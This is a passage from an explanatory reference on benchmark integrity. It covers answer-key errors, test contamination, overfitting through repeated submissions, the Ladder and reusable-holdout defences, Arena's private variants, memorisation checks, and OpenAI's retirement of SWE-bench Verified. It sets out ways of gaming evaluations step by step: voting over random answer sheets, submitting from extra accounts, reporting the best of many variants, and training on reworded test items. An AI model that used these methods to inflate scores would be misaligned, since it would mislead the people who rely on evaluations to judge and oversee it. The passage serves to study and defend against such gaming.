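The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. This turned out to be a serious problem for FrontierMath. An early second review of 35 problems had found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to systems-analysis.ru. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. People had been citing scores on the faulty version for more than a year. Errors in an answer key also do the most harm to systems that work out the answers themselves, since a system that has memorised the key gets credit even where the key is wrong.

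Bias in a private test is equally hard for outsiders to detect. Scale AI ranks models on private tests and also supplies training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the same task patterns may appear in both the tests and the training data, which would help Scale AI's clients even if no one leaked a question.

Their solution is to keep a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and exact scoring rules) private while making its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public. The SAT comes close to this, because the College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

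Publishing a test's design would help outsiders notice that a test of "reasoning" consists mostly of factual recall. It would not have exposed the wrong answers in FrontierMath, because finding those requires reading the questions themselves. The verifier can appoint reviewers who have no stake in the result and bind them to secrecy, or it can publish old questions when it replaces them, as First Proof does after every batch.

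Trashchenkov also recommends looking closely at any task that every system fails in the same way, a check that needs no outsiders. In one held-out case, all three agents named the same faulty section of a network, and the evaluator marked them wrong. The agents were right, and the evaluator had misplaced the point at which a sensor would detect the fault. The benchmark's own tests missed the error because the reference solver used the same faulty code. This check works best when systems rarely fail, since they may all fail a very hard problem simply because it is hard.

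The example also shows that publishing the method is not enough to keep a test free of errors. Anyone could have read the generator and the evaluator, but no one discovered the mistake until three agents disagreed with the grading.

### Specialising in the type of task

A developer that has never seen a test question can still train for the kind of question it expects. If it knows that a test consists of multiple-choice science questions in English, it can train its system on thousands of similar ones and neglect everything else. Truong and colleagues distinguish this from contamination because it remains possible even when every question stays secret. In the formula at the start of this reference, c is zero and the system really does have the measured ability, a, but it may not be as good at other things.

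Truong and colleagues model the problem as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them, the developer builds a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. Users care about many tasks, including some that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set that omits some of these tasks, there are always situations in which the developer's best strategy isn't the best for users. The developer gains nothing by improving at tasks it knows won't be on the test.

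If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for anything it thinks the collection might contain. How well this serves users depends on how closely the developer's expectations match their needs. Let μ(f) be the importance of task f to users and π(f) the probability that the developer assigns to it being drawn. The distance between the two is

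TV = ½ Σ |μ(f) − π(f)|

and the loss to users, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. Suppose users need coding and writing equally, but the developer expects a coding task with 60% probability. Then TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. This is a loose limit. The loss can never be larger than B anyway, so the formula says something new only when TV is below 0.25.

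The result depends on the developer being uncertain about what the test covers. A developer that correctly guesses that a secret test contains only coding tasks will train for coding, and keeping the individual questions secret makes no difference. Each round also reveals something about what the evaluator tends to test, so the evaluator has to keep adding areas it had missed, for example by following up on users' complaints about failures that no test had predicted.

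Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only tasks that depended on four of them. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for users. It did not come close when the evaluator announced the tasks. Over repeated rounds, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely adding new ones. No real developer took part, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't show how companies would respond to it.

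This advice conflicts somewhat with the case for public design, since a detailed public specification tells developers what to train for. A verifier can reduce the conflict by publishing a broad list of abilities the test may cover and keeping secret which of them the next round will include. The verifier must then test everything on the list from time to time, or developers will learn which parts they can ignore.

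Specialising is harmless when the buyer needs exactly the task on the test. For a model that will only read chest X-rays, training on chest X-rays is the right preparation. The score misleads people only when they take it as evidence of broader ability.

### Publishing questions in a form that models can't train on

Outside researchers can't use a test that is kept private, but once it is published, its questions end up in training data. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose publishing test questions in a form that lets a model answer them but not learn from them.

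The idea relies on a difference between how language models answer questions and how developers train them. A model processes a question as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and uses them while writing the answer. Software normally stores them in a cache so that the model does not have to process the question again for every new word. Al-Lawati and colleagues would withhold the question's text and publish this cache and the model's internal state at the last token, which are enough for the model to start its answer. Ordinary pretraining cannot use the cache in place of text, because it trains a model to predict each token from the ones before it, and the tokens are missing. The researchers would also publish the answers, reasoning that they are useless without the questions.

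The published form would have to meet three conditions. Recovering the original text from it must be impractical, the model must respond to it much as it would to the text, and it must be possible to translate the cache for other models, because they can't use it directly. Al-Lawati and colleagues want to do this translation by adapting a mathematical technique for moving small add-on modules between models. An imperfect translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, probably most for models that differ greatly from the one that made the cache.

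Storage is manageable, as Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes after compression. They acknowledge that the format would need changes to handle conversations and multi-step agents.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. If a model can answer a question from the cache, someone can probably recover the text by adding an instruction to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest defences such as adding noise to the cache or withholding the weights of the model that produced it. But enough noise to hide the wording could also spoil the answers, and anyone who can translate the cache for their own model can give the instruction to that model instead. A developer could also train its model to produce the published answers directly from the cached questions. The proposal therefore looks more useful for preventing benchmarks from entering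 training data by accident than for stopping a developer that wants to cheat.

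## Limiting what repeated testing reveals

A held-out set can leak even if nobody outside the verifier's team reads the questions, because every score the verifier returns reveals something about the answer key. Suppose a developer submits answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, then changes one answer and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the developer can work out the whole key after about 500 changes.

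Adaptive overfitting means fitting a system to a hidden test set by using scores from repeated submissions. It can happen without intent to cheat, because a developer that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that raise the score is partly fitting its system to that test's particular questions.

### Voting with random answers

Changing one answer at a time is slow. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

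1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Discard every sheet that scores below 50%.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

On 500 questions, random sheets average 50%, but the ones kept in the second step average nearly 52%. Each kept sheet is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. With 100 submissions the final sheet scores about 60%, and with 400 about 69%. The gain over guessing is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. On any other questions, the final sheet would still score 50%.

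Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, which works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole percent would not stop it.

An analyst can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a dataset with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label decided by coin toss. The analyst kept the columns that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, although nothing could predict the label better than chance.

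### Picking the best of 27 variants

A developer can also gain without combining anything, by testing many versions of a system and reporting the best. Suppose it tests 27 variants on 500 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.24 points

If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will average about 2.0 standard errors above the true accuracy. The developer then reports about 54.5%, of which 4.5 points are luck.

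| Variants tested | Luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, on 500 questions | In points, on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The gain from luck grows much more slowly here than in the voting attack, because the developer uses only the best score and ignores the information in the others.

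Real variants of one model get many of the same questions wrong, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is 0.75, the gain from 27 variants halves to about 2.2 points. Some variants may also be better than others, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Testing the winner again on new questions removes the part due to luck, on average, and keeps the genuine part.

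### Restricting the feedback

The simplest defence is to limit submissions, which keeps k small. This also slows honest developers, and it works only if the verifier can tell who is submitting. In June 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a competition in labelling photographs, announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used about 30 accounts to make some 200 submissions over roughly six months. The rules allowed two a week, or about 50 in that time. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised.

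Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, 0.24 points below Google's 4.82%. With 100,000 test images, the standard error was about 0.07 points, so the best of 200 equally good and independent submissions would have gained about 0.19 points by luck. Baidu's submissions were probably far from independent, so the gain from luck was probably smaller, but the lead was small enough for the extra attempts to matter.

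Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, restricts what each submission reveals:

1. The verifier chooses a step, such as 1 point.
2. The verifier scores each submission privately.
3. If the score beats the best reported score by more than the step, the verifier reports it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise the verifier reports the old best again.

If the best reported score is 70, a submission that scores 70.8 gets back 70, and one that scores 71.4 gets back 71. The voting attack then mostly fails, because each new record makes the next one less likely, so few random sheets reveal anything.

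However the developer chooses its submissions, the Ladder's reported best stays close to the true best. The error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

In Blum and Hardt's inequality, the number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. But the guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions and 100 submissions, it still allows an error of about 15 points, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in their experiments. When they attacked a version that sets its own step with a significance test, the attack produced only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, and the ranking hardly changed.

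Under the Ladder, developers get no score for a submission that fails to set a record, so they cannot see small but real improvements. Extra accounts weaken the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so 30 accounts would require 30 times as much data as one.

A stricter version reports only whether a submission beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate that with 5,000 questions and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, every record score is accurate to within 2.4 to 4.7 points at 95% confidence. They tested the method on AI agents developing machine learning models, which did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

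Dwork and colleagues take a different approach with the reusable holdout. Here the developer has a training set of its own, and the verifier uses the hidden set only to check the developer's results:

1. The verifier compares the system's score on the training set with its score on the hidden set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, the verifier returns the training score, which the developer already knew.
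3. If they differ by more, the verifier returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, testing ends.

The verifier also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can learn little from which side of it a system falls on. The number of submissions this procedure can handle grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them overfit the training set and use up the budget. On the coin-toss data, with a threshold of 4 points, the procedure prevented the false 63% result, though with settings less strict than the proof requires. Its answers can also be off by up to the threshold.

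General-purpose language models rarely have a training set that resembles the test. But the proof works with any initial estimate, so a developer could submit a predicted score for its model, and the verifier could confirm or correct it.

The strongest guarantee comes from a final set that the verifier uses only once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping such a set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Kaggle randomly divides its test data into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner afterwards. Nobody can adapt to the private part, so the usual margins of error apply to each system. With many finalists, there is a greater chance that at least one gets a misleading score by luck, but adding questions can compensate for this. A margin of 3 points at 95% confidence requires 2,050 questions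 for one system and about 3,900 if it must hold for all of 27 finalists at once. Developers can adapt to the results once the verifier has published them, so the next final test needs new questions.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. But a developer can still test many variants of a model and publish only the best.

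In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's vision leaderboard. They also found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

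The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, without telling the operators, to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the benefit of testing many variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

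Arena's operators replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. They also noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

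The operators' estimate is consistent with the best-of-27 calculation. Scaling it to 27 equally good variants gives a gain of about 10 points with 3,000 votes each, or about 17 with 1,000. Either gain is enough to move a model past several close competitors, but is far less than 100 points. A larger gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, and the operators argue that helping developers find their best model is good.

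A variant that wins votes on Arena may not be better elsewhere, and may not even be the one the developer releases. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4, which Arena's operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they then added the public version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also accused the site of giving a few large companies preferential access. The operators replied that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

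The operators have adopted neither proposal. Under Arena's rules of April 30, 2026, providers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The main safeguard applies when a provider releases a model it tested anonymously: Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. An earlier version of LMArena's policy specially marked only models from batches of more than ten. The current rule protects better against luck, provided readers wait for the new votes. But readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tried.

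### Why years of reuse did little harm

In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Five years later, two large studies found much less overfitting than researchers had feared.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

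The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones. If adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest images from their new collection.

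Kaggle's split between public and private data allowed a cleaner test, because both parts normally come from the same source. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. Even in the most popular contests, one of which had 35,000 submissions, the two scores differed by about one point at most among the top tenth of entries. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, in one case only 90 examples, or a split that wasn't properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using test sets of at least about 10,000 examples.

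One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. The number of classes may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many, and ImageNet has 1,000.

Bertran and colleagues offer a third explanation, that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words and so cannot contain much information about a particular test set. They had an AI agent develop a model using validation scores, then gave a new agent the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens. The new agent largely matched the original result. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result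 on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. A verifier could check a suspicious score the same way.

The reassuring results also depend on everyone having similar opportunities. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose the best of 30 training settings using either a separate validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually slightly, and the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way. But a ranking that mixes the two methods is unfair. Fregonara and colleagues cite one model that climbed into the top ranks of a leaderboard for predicting drug properties after being deliberately tuned on the test set.

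### Whether this carries over to language models

Some of this evidence covers language models. Three of Fregonara and colleagues' benchmarks were language tasks, though their models were tiny by current standards, and the work done by Bertran and colleagues' agents included language modelling. But many current tests have far fewer than the recommended 10,000 examples. The harder tier of FrontierMath, for instance, originally had 48 private problems. On a test of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants could gain more than 14 points by luck.

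Language model benchmarks also tend to report many scores instead of one. A submission that is mediocre overall may still be the best at one task or some combination of tasks, so many more submissions reveal something new. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if users may weight the tasks as they like, the test size needed for a reliable ranking can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the required size reaches the order of √k, compared with log k for a single ranking.

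They tried an attack on stored results from four benchmarks, using thousands of "routers", programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random. The attack then combined the successful routers by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

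| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the fresh questions. The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, so it shows what a determined developer could do without a submission limit. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

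It helps to require a minimum improvement before revealing anything, as the Ladder does. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point minimum cut false winners to 8.4% with overall scores and to 66.8% with task scores. A verifier who expects many submissions should therefore report only an overall score during development and save the task scores for a final test set. But users who care about one task then have to wait for the final test to compare models on it.

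## Checking whether a score comes from memory

A verifier often has to judge a score on a benchmark that has been public for years. It is then too late to keep the questions secret, but the verifier can still check whether a system is recalling them. The table lists five ways to do this, from strongest to weakest.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
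| Write a twin set, meaning new questions of the same kind and difficulty | The system does worse on questions it can't have seen | Training on that type of question, which raises both scores |
| Change the wording or numbers of the old questions | Some right answers depend on the original text | Training on reworded copies |
| Compare questions published before and after training ended | The system does better on older questions | New questions that repeat old ones |
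| Give part of a question and ask for the rest | The text was in the training data | Knowledge that the system uses but can't recite |
| Search the training data for matching text | The system had copies to learn from | Reworded or translated copies |

Twin sets, altered questions and date comparisons measure differences in scores. Recitation and matching text are evidence only that the model was exposed to the test material, which doesn't always change its answers.

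### A newly written twin

Suppose a system scores 80% on 500 old questions and 72% on 500 new ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 2.7 points

The gap of 8 points is about 3 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 340 comparisons. If the two sets are equally hard, recalling roughly 29% of the old questions would explain the gap, because solving the score formula from the start of this reference, 0.80 = c + (1 − c) × 0.72, gives c = 0.29.

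But if the new questions are harder, a system with no memory of the old ones could produce the same gap. Harder questions were the likely explanation for the lower scores on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet. A verifier can check for this by running a system whose training ended before the old questions existed. If that system scores 60% on the old set and 58% on the new one, about 2 points of the gap come from difficulty and 6 are left to explain. The correction also adds sampling error. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the remaining 6 points is 4.1, so the gap shrinks from 3 standard errors to 1.5. The verifier would need about 2,000 questions in each set to get back to 3.

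The best-known twin set is GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to match GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators at Scale AI wrote 2,108 problems without using language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. The team also removed some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with big numbers. The final set had 1,205 problems.

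The team checked how well the new problems matched GSM8k in three ways. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets, but this check is limited because the models are weak.

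The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that remembering a problem made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even models with a gap had real ability. For example, Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

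A gap also doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k, a rough sign of whether it had seen the text before. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest gaps was not especially likely to generate it. A developer can also cause a gap without a leak by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

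### Altering the old questions

Good new questions are expensive, so people checking a score more often alter the old ones by rewording them, changing the numbers or shuffling the options. Pairing each altered question with its original also makes the comparison more sensitive than one between two separate sets of questions. Suppose a system gets 60 of 500 questions right only in the original form and 20 right only in the altered form. Its score falls by 40 questions, or 8 percentage points. Only the 80 questions whose result changed contribute to the standard error of the difference, which is √80, or about 8.9 questions. The drop is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, compared with about 3 for the same drop between two separate sets.

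A lower score on altered questions can have causes other than memorization of the originals. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a program that rewords questions may drop a condition that the answer depends on. Some systems are also sensitive to wording, even on new problems. To check for these causes, it helps to have people solve the altered questions and to test a system that can't have seen the originals.

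A system that scores just as well on reworded questions may still have trained on other rewordings. LMSYS (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded MMLU questions, and it scored 85.9, far above the usual score for models of that size. Testing such a model on another rewording would probably not reveal that training.

### How many copies it takes

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, January 2026) measured how leaked test questions affect a model's score by deliberately adding them to the training data. The researchers used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set.

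Models that had seen ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those that had seen none. Scores jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100 copies. But even models that had seen 316 copies scored practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because they had learned the text of the solutions without learning any mathematics.

A hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the tokens the largest model was trained on. An accidental leak is unlikely to make up that share of a commercial model's training data. Fewer copies seem to be enough to distort scores on multiple-choice tests. In the experiment with the Hubble models, 16 copies distorted MMLU scores. Those models were much larger, but the format probably matters too, because a model has many chances to make a mistake when reciting a long solution. If it reproduces each token correctly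 with 99% probability, it recites a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

A verifier who controls the model's settings can use this fragility as an easy extra test by raising the temperature, which determines how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about 2. The contrast would be less clear in a commercial model, which can often solve a problem it also remembers, and so can reach the right answer without the exact wording.

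A single leaked copy of the test set didn't raise the score, but it made the models much better at predicting the test set's text. Most predicted it better than the researchers' fitted curve estimates for a model with unlimited training on clean text. A leak can therefore leave clear traces in a model without affecting its score. More training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leaked copies.

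### Paraphrases in the training data

Training data also contains many items that match a test question in substance but share little of its wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls these semantic duplicates. A training item counts as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another program that does so.

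The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. The search covered about 260 gigabytes, made up of all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. A complete search would probably have found more.

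The MBPP figure is less worrying than it might seem, because any large collection of code will include a function that flattens a list. The definition of a duplicate also counts training items that pose a more general problem than the test question. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have duplicates. The more important question is how much such duplicates raise a score.

To measure that, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Two of the three benchmarks were MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in short stories, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Where they tried several kinds of rewording, the table shows the one with the best results on the trained half.

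| Training material | Score before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
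| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

A twin set can detect memory of particular questions but not training on questions of the same type, because the twin must also be of that type. In the MuSR results, training on one half raised scores on both halves by about 22 points, so a verifier who treated the untrained half as a twin would have found no gap.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains are mostly shallow, meaning they spread to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence on related benchmarks is weaker than this suggests. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing, and the one for ZebraLogic tests science questions instead of logic puzzles. The closest match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python exercises. The HumanEval score rose by nearly 12 points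 after training on reworded MBPP questions, which looks like some real improvement at writing short programs.

They also tested a more realistic share of duplicates. In a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples, they replaced 500 with reworded copies of half the MuSR questions, four for each question. All three models they tried scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after clean training. That share matches the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result is a better guide to benchmarks of common exercises than to benchmarks of unusual problems.

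### Before and after the training cutoff

If a benchmark's questions have dates, the verifier can compare a system's scores on questions published before the developer stopped collecting training data with its scores on later ones. This takes almost no effort, but the newer questions may be harder or cover different topics. Comparing two systems with different cutoffs helps to show whether contamination or a change in the questions caused a drop in scores. If one system's training data ends in January and the other's in July, contamination should make the first system's scores fall after January and the second's after July. If both systems' scores fall after January, the questions probably got harder.

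The stated cutoff may also be too early, because it often describes the main body of training text, and developers may add newer data in later stages. A steady score doesn't rule out recall, since new questions may reuse old ones.

### Asking for the missing part

If a model can complete a question from only part of its text, it has probably seen the question before. The Decoder reports that researchers tested Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for memorisation by giving the models only the first 60% of maths problems. The models' performance dropped sharply on newly created benchmarks.

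A system that reproduces distinctive text word for word has probably seen it before, but the verifier has to check that the prompt didn't reveal the text and that the system couldn't have guessed it. The system may also have seen the text somewhere other than the benchmark. It helps to try the same prompts on questions written after training ended, to see how often the system guesses right.

Failure to recite a benchmark proves very little, because a system can benefit from text it can't reproduce. Statistical detectors look for unusual confidence in familiar text, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most did little better than chance on reasoning models that had trained on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Detecting Data Contamination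 in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. They put examples from a dataset into the prompt, which usually makes a model more confident on a dataset it hasn't seen but can make it less confident on one it trained on.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix real software. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The system gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched a model.

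In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or flaws in the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never gave. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven had other problems. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had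 trouble with, but 82 tasks are still 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a system with no prior knowledge of the tasks could score at most about 84%.

The flawed tasks also helped expose memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the project involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct. Any verifier can treat success on a task that can't be solved from the information given as a reason to suspect that the system got the information elsewhere, although a lucky guess is possible.

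OpenAI then set one model to question others about every task in the benchmark. The interrogator was GPT-5, and the targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure was:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution.
2. It had 15 turns to get the target to reveal details of the task, and could change its instructions and approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the target's answer.
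3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information specific to the task the target had produced.
4. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
5. Staff reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models could recite material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of one fix from a fragment of the task's description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. Claude named the right file and method in another project and quoted a comment from it word for word. The comment is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the benchmark, because it was in the project's public code before the fix, but Claude also identified which lines the fix had changed.

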